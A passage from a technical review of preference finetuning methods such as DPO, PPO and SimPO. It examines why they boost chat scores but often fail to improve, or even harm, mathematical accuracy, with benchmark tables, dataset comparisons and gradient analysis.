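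Format problems can also exaggerate gains. After supervised finetuning, the larger model often repeated itself until it reached the token limit. DPO reduced the share of MMLU responses that hit this limit from 33.7% to 7.9%, and the MMLU score rose by 15.9 points while the other four categories in the benchmark changed little. Cheng and colleagues attribute the rise to the model finishing its answers, which is a useful improvement but doesn't mean the model knew more.

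Anyone who sees a sudden change in accuracy can rescore the same responses with a more lenient scoring program and read a sample of the responses it still marks wrong. If most of the change disappears, the model mainly learned a different way of presenting its answers.

### Ceilings and small test sets

High starting scores limit how many points a model can gain. In Gao and colleagues' results, a Qwen-2.5 model already solved 81.4% of GSM8K problems before preference finetuning. SimPO raised this to 85.2%, which is only 3.8 points higher but cut the number of errors by about a fifth. Errors in a benchmark's reference answers can also keep the highest achievable score below 100%.

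Chance matters too. For a score p on n independent questions, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The standard error of a 50% score is about 1.4 points on GSM8K's 1,319 test problems, 1.8 on AlpacaEval's 805 instructions, 2.2 on Math500 and 9 on the 30 problems in a year's AIME. Sampling many answers to each AIME problem reduces the variation between runs, but it can't show whether those 30 problems are representative.

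Researchers can reduce the noise by comparing two models problem by problem, since both answer the same easy and hard questions. In the hypothetical example, the 12-point accuracy gain on 500 problems would have a standard error of 1.8 points with this method, and 3.1 points if researchers treated the two scores as independent. On 30 problems, the standard error would be about 7 points even with the problem-by-problem comparison.

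Ceiling effects consistently make mathematics gains look smaller, while sampling noise can raise or lower a result, so noise is a poor explanation for a pattern that recurs across many models. But repeated runs on one benchmark provide less evidence than the same number of independent runs would, because they share the same problems and often the same few starting models.

### Using the same kind of score for both

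TruthfulQA and GSM8K both have fixed reference answers, so comparing gains on them doesn't depend on a judge or an opponent. Xiao and colleagues evaluated Mistral-Base and Llama-3-Base on both benchmarks after DPO and SimPO, each with and without their truncation method. Across these eight runs, TruthfulQA scores rose by 7 to 14 points, while GSM8K changes ranged from a loss of 5 points to a gain of 3. Each model started with broadly similar scores on the two tests. Mistral-Base scored 40% on TruthfulQA and 34% on GSM8K, and Llama-3-Base scored 45% and 51%, so a ceiling on scores can't explain the contrast.

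The comparison still isn't perfectly even. TruthfulQA, as these evaluations run it, measures the probabilities that the model assigns to listed answers, while GSM8K requires the model to write a solution and present the result correctly. This difference appears to matter a great deal. Three groups report scores for the same public version of Llama-3-Base before and after DPO on UltraFeedback:

| Source | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
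|---|---|---|
| Meng and colleagues | 45.3 → 53.5 | 46.3 → 38.7 |
| Gao and colleagues | 45.3 → 53.5 | 50.6 → 54.8 |
| Xiao and colleagues | 45.3 → 53.7 | 50.8 → 53.6 |

The TruthfulQA scores are almost identical, which suggests that the trained models were similar, but GSM8K scores fell by 8 points in one evaluation and rose by 3 or 4 in the others. Differences in how the groups prompted the model or extracted its answers probably caused this, though differences between training runs could have contributed. On Mistral-Base, by contrast, all three groups found that DPO lowered GSM8K scores by 5 to 10 points.

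Another approach is to compare two ways of improving a model on each benchmark separately, which avoids converting one scale into the other. Ivison and colleagues' results allow this. When they used their 70-billion-parameter reward model, trained on UltraFeedback, to select the best of 16 responses, GSM8K accuracy rose from 46% to 67%, and the AlpacaEval 2 win rate rose from 5% to 22%. Evidently, accuracy can show large gains when the sampled responses include better answers.

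With the same reward model, PPO training scored higher than selection on AlpacaEval 2, at 27%, but 9 points lower on GSM8K, at 58%. A difference between the two scales can't explain this reversal. The SFT model's samples included correct solutions that the reward model could pick out but that PPO hadn't taught the policy to produce on its first attempt.

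## What the training pairs and their graders teach

The 70-billion-parameter reward model in that comparison was trained on UltraFeedback, which consists mainly of general prompts. If preference pairs rarely contrast a right solution with a wrong one, training on them, offline or online, may teach little mathematics. The pairs may include too few maths problems, or the grader may often have chosen the wrong solution.

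### Fourteen datasets, one model

Ivison and colleagues trained the same 13-billion-parameter SFT model with DPO on 14 preference datasets, counting two versions of UltraFeedback separately. The table shows six of these datasets. The reasoning score averages GSM8K and BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. The instruction-following score combines both versions of AlpacaEval with IFEval, and the factuality score is the MMLU score.

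| Training pairs | Number of pairs | Instruction following | Truthfulness | Reasoning | Factuality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | – | 44.2 | 56.6 | 47.8 | 55.4 |
| UltraFeedback, average of aspect scores | 60,908 | 52.8 | 69.3 | 50.9 | 55.3 |
| UltraFeedback, overall score | 60,908 | 51.1 | 67.6 | 48.8 | 55.6 |
| Nectar (model-written responses) | 180,099 | 47.8 | 68.2 | 47.8 | 55.3 |
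| Chatbot Arena 2024 (users' votes) | 34,269 | 50.7 | 56.7 | 50.4 | 55.7 |
| Anthropic's dialogues | 158,530 | 45.4 | 65.6 | 46.0 | 54.7 |
| PRM800k (mathematics solutions) | 6,949 | 43.4 | 54.7 | 49.7 | 55.3 |

Instruction following improved with 13 of the 14 datasets and truthfulness with 12, but reasoning improved with only 7. Factuality never changed by more than a point. The best dataset, UltraFeedback with averaged aspect scores, added 8.6 points on instruction following and 12.7 on truthfulness, but only 3.1 on reasoning.

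The two versions of UltraFeedback use the same prompts but select the preferred response differently. One uses an overall score from GPT-4, and the other averages GPT-4's scores for separate aspects of the response. Averaging raised the reasoning result by 2 points, so better labels can help without new prompts.

Using stronger models to write the responses didn't help in the same way. Ivison and colleagues built three sets of 10,000 pairs from the responses of UltraFeedback's strongest, middling and weakest models. Training on the strongest models' responses gave the lowest reasoning score, 46.5, compared with 48.5 for the middle group and 47.3 for the weakest.

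Some of the reasoning gain may have little to do with mathematical content. About 10,000 UltraFeedback pairs whose prompts came from UltraChat, a collection of dialogues, raised the reasoning score to 50.6, almost as high as the whole dataset did. A set of just 2,339 pairs about questions with false premises raised it to 49.2. These pairs may have taught the model to lay out its reasoning or finish its answers properly, which would help on many kinds of problem.

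### How much of the data is mathematics

*UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) describes a dataset of 63,967 prompts from six sources, none of which is a mathematics dataset. The prompts include 20,000 from ShareGPT, a collection of users' conversations with ChatGPT, and 10,000 each from UltraChat and Evol-Instruct, the latter a set of instructions that a language model had made more complex. The rest are questions designed to elicit falsehoods and a range of language tasks from FLAN, including 3,000 prompts from its subset with step-by-step reasoning.

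Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data is the Algorithm*, used a language model to categorise the prompts in several preference datasets. It classified only 3.6% of UltraFeedback, roughly 2,200 pairs, as mathematics. They then trained versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B that had been through the same supervised finetuning, using DPO on each dataset with the same training settings. The "ORPO mixture" in the table is a dataset that shares its name with the ORPO loss, which these runs didn't use.

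| Training pairs | Share mathematics | GSM8K, Llama | GSM8K, Qwen | MATH, Llama | MATH, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO mixture | 29% | +5.8 | +6.1 | +8.3 | +5.7 |
| TuluDPO | 17% | +3.3 | +5.6 | +10.6 | +6.9 |
| UltraFeedback | 3.6% | +2.3 | +3.7 | +6.7 | +3.0 |
| HelpSteer | 3.3% | +0.7 | +0.6 | +2.8 | +1.5 |
| Code-Preference-Pairs | none | +0.2 | +1.0 | +3.0 | +0.1 |

The two datasets with the most mathematics gave the largest gains for both models on both benchmarks. Every run used the same offline method, so this is good evidence that part of the shortfall comes from the data.

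But the gains grew much more slowly than the amount of mathematics. TuluDPO has about 270,000 pairs, so a 17% share is around 46,000 mathematics pairs, about twenty times as many as in UltraFeedback. Yet TuluDPO added only about one and a half times as many points on GSM8K as UltraFeedback did. The 17% figure is uncertain, because another table in the same work lists mathematics as 5.3% of TuluDPO. Some of Llama's gain on MATH probably came from presenting answers in the expected form, since its score started at just 12% and code pairs without any mathematics raised it by 3 points.

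GSM8K scores rose in all ten of these runs but usually fell in Meng and colleagues' experiments, which also used UltraFeedback prompts. So a small share of mathematics doesn't by itself cause a decline. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) also reports gains from the original UltraFeedback pairs with three preference algorithms. GSM8K improved by 3.7 to 7.4 points, and AlpacaEval 2 by 7.2 to 56.8. The choice of algorithm affected the chat score much more than the mathematics score.

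Djuhera and colleagues also built a new mixture from all five datasets. They kept a pair if its prompt was clear and an independent reward model scored the chosen response higher, then added 17,000 more pairs, mostly mathematics and code. The mixture, UltraMix, is 30% smaller than TuluDPO, but it raised Qwen's MATH score to 49.6%, compared with 43.1% for TuluDPO. On Llama, the difference was under 1 point.

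The last 3,000 pairs added were general questions and reasoning tasks rather than mathematics. GSM8K scores rose by about 1.5 points for both models, which is close to each score's sampling error.

### How often the chosen solution is right

To create UltraFeedback, Cui and colleagues sampled four of 17 language models for each prompt and had GPT-4 score their responses from 1 to 5 on instruction following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. Correctness falls partly under truthfulness and partly under helpfulness, and both scores also cover many other qualities. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) describes the usual way of turning the scores into pairs. The response with the highest overall score becomes the chosen one, and one of the other three is picked at random as the rejected one.

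This procedure wastes many mathematics problems even with a perfect grader. Suppose each of the four solutions has an independent 50% chance of being correct. Then 58% of pairs would have a correct chosen solution and a wrong rejected one, 35% would have two correct solutions, and 6% would have two wrong ones. If each solution had only a 20% chance of being correct, 41% of pairs would have two wrong solutions.

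A grader that judged only style would do much worse. If half the solutions were correct, it would prefer a correct solution to a wrong one in 25% of pairs and a wrong solution to a correct one in another 25%. These preferences would cancel out, so the pairs would teach nothing about correctness overall.

GPT-4 probably falls somewhere between the two. Cui and colleagues compared its judgements with those of three people on responses from their own model and a competitor. The judgements mostly agreed on writing and question answering, but diverged on reasoning, which included mathematics, code and logic. An expert then worked out the correct answers, and the shares of wins, ties and losses closely matched the people's verdicts. GPT-4's judgements had included too few ties and too many losses. The percentages are consistent with a sample of only 19 comparisons, which is too small to give an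 error rate for the whole dataset.

Djuhera and colleagues found that an independent reward model agreed with the chosen label in only 70–80% of pairs in UltraFeedback and three other datasets. This agreement rate doesn't measure how many chosen solutions are correct, because the reward model makes mistakes and most of the pairs aren't mathematics. For prompts with known answers, running a verifier on both responses would directly count the pairs that are ordered correctly, ordered wrongly or equal in correctness.

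### What a larger reward model adds

PPO learns from the pairs only through a reward model, so a more capable reward model might get more out of the same data. Ivison and colleagues tested this with reward models of 13 and 70 billion parameters, both trained on UltraFeedback. They first had each reward model pick the best of the same 16 samples from the SFT model. The last column shows the smaller reward model's gain over a single sample as a share of the larger one's gain.

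| Benchmark | Single sample | Picked by 13B | Picked by 70B | Share of gain reached by 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | 78.9 | 91.6 | 92.6 | 93% |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 5.0 | 20.5 | 22.4 | 89% |
| GSM8K | 46.0 | 60.5 | 67.0 | 69% |
| HumanEval+ (code) | 19.3 | 29.3 | 37.2 | 56% |
| IFEval | 43.4 | 47.1 | 51.0 | 49% |
| BBH | 49.5 | 50.0 | 59.9 | 5% |

The small reward model was almost as useful as the large one for chat, but clearly worse at picking correct answers. It still raised GSM8K accuracy by 14.5 points.

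A reward model reads a finished response and outputs a score without writing any working of its own. Clear structure or a friendly tone is visible throughout a response, but a mathematical solution can go wrong at a single multiplication, which the model has to detect while reading. A larger model can do more of this checking.

The training loss adds to the problem because it rewards any feature that predicts the label. Few UltraFeedback labels depend on a calculation, so a small model can do well on this loss by learning which features of ordinary prose GPT-4 rates highly.

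PPO training showed a similar split. Replacing the 13B reward model with the 70B one raised the GSM8K score from 53% to 58%, but AlpacaEval 2 rose only from 26.1% to 26.7%, and the average across all benchmarks from 62.2 to 62.8. The 70B run also used a weaker KL penalty, so reward model size may not account for the whole 5-point difference on GSM8K.

Training the reward model on more data was less successful. Ivison and colleagues trained two more reward models on about 260,000 preference pairs from six datasets, including PRM800k. The 13B version's score on RewardBench, a test of whether reward models prefer the better of two responses, rose from 61.0 to 79.8, but the policy's GSM8K accuracy after PPO fell from 53% to 51%. PRM800k supplied less than 3% of this mixture, so the experiment provides little evidence about a reward model trained mainly on correctness.

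At 70B, the reward models trained on UltraFeedback and on the mixture reached 67.0% and 67.5% on GSM8K when picking from the SFT model's samples. But PPO reached 58% with the UltraFeedback reward model and 51.5% with the other. A reward model can evidently rank the SFT model's solutions well and still be a poor guide once training has changed what the policy writes.

### Prompts that the reward model can't judge

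PPO needs no labelled responses to its training prompts, so researchers can easily add mathematics problems. Ivison and colleagues raised GSM8K accuracy to 62%, their best result, by using a 70B reward model and prompts from GSM8K's training set. The training problems closely resembled the test problems, so this doesn't show that accuracy would rise as much on other mathematics problems.

Other mathematics prompts were less useful. The researchers collected them from UltraFeedback and two sets of real conversations, using a language model to tag each prompt's subject. The policy can learn from a new problem only if the reward model scores correct solutions above incorrect ones. The 70B reward model trained on UltraFeedback did not work well with these prompts, and the 13B one gave worse results with any prompts other than UltraFeedback's.

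They also tried to improve mathematics and code without losing general ability. They added 20,000 mathematics prompts and 20,000 code prompts to the UltraFeedback prompts, then sampled the usual number from the combined pool. With each of the four reward models, GSM8K accuracy changed by between −1.5 and +1.5 points, and the overall average fell.

A Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters scored 58.6 on reasoning after supervised finetuning and 60.8 after PPO with UltraFeedback prompts and a 70B reward model, but only 40.6 in the run with the mixed prompts. In that run, its code score was also 7 points lower and its truthfulness score 10 points lower than with the UltraFeedback prompts.

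Unfamiliar prompts can't be the whole explanation, because the same reward model and prompt mixture lowered the 13B policy's reasoning score by less than a point. Instability is another possible cause, since Ivison and colleagues reused the hyperparameters from their earlier model, and PPO had sometimes collapsed in their longer runs. Repeating the run with different random seeds would help show whether instability was responsible. The collapse did not affect all skills equally, as instruction following was still 10 points above the SFT model afterward.

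Whether PPO helped or harmed Llama 3's reasoning depended on the reward model. With the ordinary prompts, the reasoning score fell from 58.6 to 57.0 when the reward model had 8 billion parameters, but rose to 60.8 when it had 70 billion.

### Replacing the reward model with a verifier

A verifier's labels are nearly always right. Suppose instead that a grader comparing a correct solution with a wrong one prefers the correct one with probability q and errs at random. At the start of DPO training, the average push towards correct solutions is then proportional to 2q − 1. A grader that is right 60% of the time provides 20% of the push that perfect labels would, and one that is right 75% of the time provides 50%.

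The noise also limits how far training should go. The average DPO loss on these pairs is lowest when

$$\beta \times (\text{gap in log-ratios}) = \log\frac{q}{1-q}$$

This equals 0.41 for q = 0.6 and 1.10 for q = 0.75. The limit on the gap between the two solutions disappears as q approaches 1, so a verifier also removes it.

Some of real graders' mistakes are systematic. If a reward model gives higher scores to longer solutions, more data or more optimisation will teach the policy to write longer solutions, and the errors won't average out. A verifier can't make this particular mistake because it checks only the final answer.

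Training on pairs graded only for correctness can improve reasoning but weaken other skills. PRM800k contains solutions whose correctness is known, and Ivison and colleagues used only problems with one correct and one wrong attempt, taking the correct one as chosen. These pairs raised reasoning by 1.9 points even though PRM800k was the smallest of the 14 datasets. But it was the only dataset that lowered instruction following, and it reduced truthfulness by nearly 2 points. Whether DPO can make good use of correctness pairs is a separate question that depends on the loss.

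Djuhera and colleagues' more recent comparison includes a dataset of code pairs. The rejected programs often have visible faults, such as missing features or syntax errors, though in some pairs both programs work equally well and the chosen one just has more comments. Training on these pairs raised scores on HumanEval, a programming benchmark, by about 12 points on both models, more than training on any of the other four datasets. It added a point or less on GSM8K, so learning to avoid broken programs apparently didn't carry over to maths word problems.

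### Rubrics for open-ended tasks

Summaries and advice have no single reference answer to check them against. One possible substitute is a rubric, a list of criteria that a good response should meet. For a summary of a post about a missed deadline, the criteria might be that it mentions the deadline, says who missed it and stays under 50 words. A program can check the word count, and a language model can judge the other two criteria more easily than it can judge overall quality. Rubrics could therefore give open-ended tasks some of the reliability that verifiers bring to mathematics.

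The evidence so far is mixed. In *AIR*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared six ways of prompting a judge, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, to score responses, then trained the same 8-billion-parameter model with DPO on each set of labels. With the simplest prompt, the judge scored one response at a time, and the trained model's average across five benchmarks rose from 34.0 to 43.5. With the most elaborate, the judge saw two responses and detailed guidelines that a language model had written for the task, and had to give an explanation. The average then rose only to 40.3.

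He et al. suggest that the checklist limited what the judge could consider. But most of the 3-point gap came from showing the judge two responses instead of one, which lowered performance by 2.0 points when no guidelines were given. Replacing general guidelines with detailed ones lowered it by 0.9. They didn't test detailed guidelines with one response at a time, so rubrics might do better in that format. UltraFeedback's averaged aspect scores also did better than its overall score, which suggests that splitting up a judgement can help.

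The choice of scoring prompt mattered more for chat than for reasoning. On Arena-Hard, the score rose from 13.8 to 33.8 with the simplest prompt and to 29.6 with the most elaborate. On a suite of tests developed for reasoning models, it rose from 55.8 to 58.3 and 57.7, respectively. Rewording a judge's instructions apparently does little to help it recognise correct reasoning.

### Pairs from a stronger and a weaker model

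Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) found in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* that DPO can improve a model's mathematics without anyone checking the solutions. They hypothesise that a model can learn from the contrast between two responses even when it already writes better than both. The Olmo 3 developers applied this hypothesis in their DPO stage.

The first demonstration of this used a deliberately trivial goal, changing the number of sections with bold headings in a response. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote an average of 5.9 such sections. Supervised finetuning on responses with three sections reduced the average to 4.4, but DPO on pairs in which a three-section response was preferred to a two-section one raised it to 81.1, with nearly every word becoming a heading. Reversing the preference lowered the average to 1.1. In both cases, the model learned the direction of the preference and went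 beyond the section counts in the examples.

The main experiment used Tülu-3-8B-SFT. Its developers had built their own preference dataset by generating responses with large models, and they paid about $10,000 to score them with GPT-4o. Geng and colleagues used the same prompts but took every chosen response from a small model and every rejected one from an even smaller model in the same family. The table shows the gap between these two models' scores on each mathematics benchmark and how much the 8B model improved.

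| Chosen over rejected | Writers' gap, GSM8K | Gain, GSM8K | Writers' gap, MATH | Gain, MATH | Gain, AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3B over 1.5B | 11.5 | +7.4 | 21.5 | +11.4 | +23.9 |
| Llama 3B over 1B | 31.3 | +5.5 | 18.5 | +9.7 | +12.7 |
| Qwen 1.5B over 0.5B | 27.0 | +3.8 | 14.4 | +8.7 | +3.6 |

The best of these pairings, which used Qwen 3B responses as the preferred answers and Qwen 1.5B responses as the rejected ones, raised MATH from 31.2% to 42.6% and GSM8K from 76.0% to 83.4%. Training on the expensive original dataset gave 42.6% on MATH and 84.2% on GSM8K.

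The pairs can teach correctness despite many errors because the model that writes the chosen solutions is right more often than the one that writes the rejected solutions. The share of pairs where only the chosen solution is correct, minus the share where only the rejected one is, equals the difference between the two models' accuracies, however much their mistakes overlap. With Qwen 3B and 1.5B on problems like GSM8K's, correctly ordered pairs outnumber reversed ones by 11.5 in every 100. If a verifier selected the pairs, all 100 would be correctly ordered.

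The Qwen pair with the smallest gap on GSM8K produced the largest gain there, so the surplus can't explain everything. The model probably also learned from how the stronger writer set out its solutions. On MATH, larger gaps did come with larger gains, but three pairs of writers are too few to establish a trend.

The writers were also less weak in mathematics than they might seem, since all three chosen writers beat the 8B model on MATH. Qwen 3B was no stronger than the 8B model on average, but its MATH score of 63.1% was about twice as high as the 8B model's. GSM8K is a fairer test because Qwen 1.5B was weaker than the 8B model there, solving only 66.2% of the problems. The 8B model still improved from 76.0% to 79.8% by learning to prefer Qwen 1.5B's responses to those of Qwen 0.5B.

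Better labels made little difference. Geng and colleagues labelled the best-performing pairs by assuming that the larger model's response was better, and GPT-4o agreed in 80.5% of them. When they relabelled those pairs with GPT-4o's preferences, the trained model scored 40.6% on MATH, compared with 42.6% with the original labels.

They also prove a version of the hypothesis for a simple yes-or-no classifier. The classifier has parameters θ and predicts yes for an input x with probability σ(θ·x), while the true answers depend on a parameter vector θ*. A stronger teacher supplies the chosen label y_c, a weaker one supplies the rejected label y_r, and each label is 1 for yes or 0 for no. The update from each pair is proportional to

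$$\nabla_\theta \log p(y_c \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log p(y_r \mid x) = (y_c - y_r)\,x$$

The update is zero when the teachers agree. Averaged over inputs drawn from a standard normal distribution, the update points from the weaker teacher's parameters towards the stronger teacher's, after both are scaled to length 1. Its component along the true parameters θ* is proportional to α_c − α_r, where α_c and α_r are the cosines of the angles between θ* and the stronger and weaker teachers' parameters, respectively. Since α_c is larger than α_r, this component always points towards θ*, however poor both teachers are.

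The rest of the update comes from the teachers' errors and can reinforce the classifier's own errors. When the classifier has many parameters, most teachers' errors are nearly unrelated to its own, so the useful part of the update usually outweighs the rest if training stops early enough. Language models trained on similar text may share more errors with each other than the proof's typical teachers share with the classifier.

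Geng and colleagues tested how much better the chosen response needs to be than the rejected one. They made 21 datasets, one from each pairing of seven Qwen models, and had GPT-4o rate the responses from 1 to 5. Average performance improved as the difference in ratings grew to about 0.55, then levelled off. Once the chosen responses came from a model as good as the one being trained, improving them further added little.

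Two pairings made the 8B model worse than it was before DPO. In both, the chosen responses came from Qwen's 72B model and the rejected ones from its 32B or 14B model. During training, the probabilities of both the chosen and rejected responses fell. Geng and colleagues suggest that this is especially harmful when both responses are much better than the model's own, because training then makes good solutions less likely.

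## Why contrasting whole solutions can harm mathematics

DPO can lower accuracy even when all the training problems are mathematical and a verifier has confirmed that every chosen solution is correct and every rejected one is wrong. Its loss depends on how much the probability of the correct solution rises relative to that of the wrong one, so the loss can fall even if the correct solution becomes less likely.

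### What the gradient pushes up and down

For one pair, let m be β times the gap between the two log-ratios. The gradient of the DPO loss is

$$\nabla \mathcal{L} = -\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\big[\nabla \log \pi(y_c \mid x) - \nabla \log \pi(y_r \mid x)\big]$$

Each update moves the parameters opposite to the loss gradient, which pushes the chosen solution's log-probability up and the rejected solution's down. The factor σ(−m) weights the pair and shrinks as the gap between the two log-probabilities grows.

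A solution's log-probability is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. If the chosen and rejected solutions open with the same words, the gradients for those tokens cancel exactly, so the training signal begins at the first token where the solutions differ. From there, training pushes down the probability of every token in the rejected solution, even those unrelated to the mistake.

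If Tom buys 3 boxes of 12 pencils and gives away 8, the chosen solution might be "Tom starts with 3 × 12 = 36 pencils and gives away 8, so he has 28 left," and the rejected one "There are 3 × 12 = 36 pencils in total. After giving away 8, Tom has 26." The solutions differ from the first word, so none of their token terms cancel exactly in the DPO loss, and DPO lowers the probability of the correct multiplication in the rejected solution along with that of the faulty subtraction. The chosen solution contains the same multiplication in a similar context, which partly offsets this. But when a long solution goes wrong only near the end, most of the tokens whose probability DPO lowers belong to correct steps.

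### How a correct solution becomes less likely

Suppose β = 0.1 and training changes the log-probability of the correct (chosen) solution by −2 and that of the rejected one by −10. The loss is then 0.37, even though the correct solution has become about seven times less likely. If the changes were +1 and 0 instead, the correct solution would become almost three times more likely, but the loss would be higher, at 0.64.

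It may seem odd that this can happen when every update pushes the chosen solution up. The reason is that both solutions depend on the same parameters, so pushing one down can drag the other down too. Let g_c and g_r be the gradients of the two log-probabilities. After a small step of plain gradient descent, the changes are approximately

$$\Delta \log \pi(y_c \mid x) \approx k\,\big(\lVert g_c\rVert^2 - g_c \cdot g_r\big), \qquad \Delta \log \pi(y_r \mid x) \approx k\,\big(g_c \cdot g_r - \lVert g_r\rVert^2\big)$$

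where k is a positive constant. The first change minus the second is k‖g_c − g_r‖², which is never negative, so the gap can't shrink. But the chosen solution becomes less likely whenever g_c · g_r is larger than ‖g_c‖². This happens when the two gradients point in similar directions and the rejected solution's gradient is sufficiently large. For example, if g_c has length 1, g_r has length 2 and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.8, the chosen solution's log-probability changes by −0.6k and the rejected one's by −2.4k.

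Pairs of mathematical solutions could easily meet these conditions. Two attempts at one problem share numbers, phrases and often most of their steps, which makes their gradients similar. The rejected solution's gradient tends to be larger if the solution is longer, since more tokens contribute, or if the policy gives the solution a low probability, since improbable tokens have larger gradients.

Accuracy doesn't have to fall when the chosen solution becomes less likely, though. It depends on the total probability of all correct solutions, and any one of them is a tiny part of that total. Accuracy falls only if the lost probability moves to incorrect solutions rather than to other correct ones.

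### Why the same fall may cost more in mathematics

One hypothesis is that the lost probability mostly goes to other acceptable responses in summarisation and chat, but often to wrong ones in mathematics. A summary that begins "A student" may be just as good as one that begins "The poster", whereas the only correct number after "3 × 12 =" is 36.

Suppose a solution contains ten tokens like that 36, and the model gets each one right with probability 0.99. It gets all ten right about 90% of the time. If training lowers each token's log-probability by 0.05, a total of 0.5, that rate drops to 55%. The same total decrease spread over words like "so" and "therefore" might not affect accuracy.

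Lu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) point out in *Step-Controlled DPO* that many different lines of reasoning can reach the correct answer to a mathematics problem. The difference from summarisation and helpfulness is more plausibly that each of these solutions has certain points where no substitute is acceptable than that mathematics problems have few acceptable responses.

To test this, researchers could train one model on correctly labelled pairs for both summarisation and mathematics and track the log-probabilities of the chosen responses. Tang and colleagues observed falling likelihoods on chat data too, so both tasks should provide cases to compare. If the hypothesis is right, summaries should stay good after a fall in likelihood that reduces accuracy in mathematics, and the tokens that state mathematical results should become less probable as accuracy drops. If those tokens keep their probabilities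 while accuracy drops, the cause is something else.

### Plain DPO on mathematical pairs

*Full-Step-DPO* (Xu, Mao and colleagues, 2025) reports some of the worst results for DPO in mathematics. The experiments started from four models that already had supervised finetuning on mathematics, and used training problems derived from GSM8K and MATH. For each problem, the researchers sampled 32 solutions and paired each of four correct ones with each of four incorrect ones, giving 16 pairs. The table gives accuracy on MATH and then GSM8K for plain DPO and two methods that work with individual reasoning steps.

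| Starting model | Before | DPO | Step-DPO | Full-Step-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMath-Mistral-7B | 28.2 / 77.7 | 24.8 / 70.7 | 28.9 / 79.6 | 30.5 / 81.4 |
| Llama-3-8B-SFT | 32.6 / 78.5 | 23.4 / 62.3 | 31.8 / 80.1 | 35.0 / 82.0 |
| DeepSeekMath-Base-SFT | 51.7 / 86.4 | 51.7 / 87.3 | 52.9 / 86.6 | 53.2 / 87.9 |
| Qwen2-7B-SFT | 53.9 / 88.3 | 20.0 / 27.3 | 54.9 / 88.4 | 55.4 / 89.3 |

Plain DPO lowered both scores for three of the four models. Qwen2's GSM8K accuracy fell from 88.3% to 27.3%. Xu and colleagues also tested the models on problems from China's 2023 university entrance exam and on undergraduate science problems. On these two tests, plain DPO lowered six of the eight scores.

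Qwen2's accuracy fell so far that the model seems more likely to have stopped writing usable solutions than to be making a few more arithmetic mistakes. The accuracies don't show whether falling likelihood of the chosen solutions caused the collapse. Reading a sample of the outputs and tracking the log-probabilities of those solutions would help to find out.

DPO doesn't always harm mathematical performance. Lu and colleagues also trained MetaMath-Mistral-7B, and their scores before DPO matched those of Xu and colleagues. But plain DPO raised Lu and colleagues' MATH score from 28.2% to 28.7% and their GSM8K score from 77.7% to 81.0%. After DPO, the two groups' GSM8K results differ by about 10 points. Since the starting scores match, a difference in evaluation is unlikely to explain this gap.

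The training settings may explain much of the difference. Lu and colleagues used a learning rate of 1 × 10⁻⁷ and β = 0.5 for this model, while Xu and colleagues report 5 × 10⁻⁷ and β = 0.05. A pair's weight falls from 0.50 to 0.31 when β times the gap reaches 0.8, which takes a gap of 1.6 with β = 0.5 and 16 with β = 0.05. Under Xu and colleagues' settings, training on a pair can therefore widen the gap ten times as far before the pair's weight falls this much, and the learning rate is five times higher.

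Lu and colleagues also used different preference pairs, making about one per problem, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the settings. Still, anyone whose mathematics scores drop after DPO can easily rerun it with a larger β and a lower learning rate before changing the loss.

### Pairs from small and large models

The model that generated the solutions may also affect whether the chosen one becomes more likely. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training*, compared two sets of about 70,000 pairs. Qwen3 base models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters generated the solutions in one set, and a much stronger 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model generated those in the other. In both cases, they applied DPO after supervised finetuning on mathematics and then trained the model with GRPO.

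The table shows average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks. The 32B model had no GRPO stage, and Li and colleagues tried the small models' pairs only at 4B and 8B.

| Model trained | No DPO | DPO, 235B model's pairs | DPO, small models' pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 21.6 | 18.3 | – |
| Qwen3 4B | 54.2 | 50.5 | 54.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 58.4 | 58.5 | 59.3 |
| Qwen3 14B | 67.2 | 67.3 | – |
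| Olmo 3 32B | 68.9 | 70.3 | – |

The stronger 235B model's pairs lowered accuracy by more than 3 points on the two smallest models, made almost no difference at 8B and 14B, and raised it slightly at 32B. Li and colleagues suggest that small models often can't reproduce the 235B model's solutions. In their 4B runs, the small models' pairs made chosen solutions more likely and rejected ones less likely. With the 235B model's pairs, the gap in likelihood between chosen and rejected solutions grew mostly because the rejected ones became less likely.

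This fits the two pairings that made Geng and colleagues' 8B model worse. But Li and colleagues' two sets differ in more than who wrote the solutions. All the small models' pairs contrast a correct solution with a wrong one. In the other set, almost half the pairs contrast two correct solutions, with the rejected one at least 1.5 times as long as the chosen one. For these pairs, DPO by design pushes down the probability of a correct solution, and that solution is likely to have the larger gradient because it is longer.

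The sets also use partly different problems, and all the scores compared at 4B and 8B were measured after GRPO. In the GRPO runs that followed DPO, validation accuracy rose briefly and then crashed, so Li and colleagues reported the best stable checkpoint. The 4-point difference at 4B is therefore suggestive but doesn't measure the effect of DPO alone.

Li and colleagues' method uses pairs of solutions without training the model to make any solution less likely. Ordinary supervised finetuning teaches the model to write a short comparison of two solutions and say which has the better reasoning. After the same later stages, the model averaged 55.8% at 4B and 60.6% at 8B, about a percentage point higher than with the better of the two DPO sets. The 235B model wrote the training comparisons, so its judgement could account for part of this small advantage.

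### Keeping the chosen solution likely

The most direct repair is to reward the chosen solution's probability itself. Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, add the usual supervised loss on the chosen solution to the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} - \frac{\alpha}{|y_c|}\,\log \pi(y_c \mid x)$$

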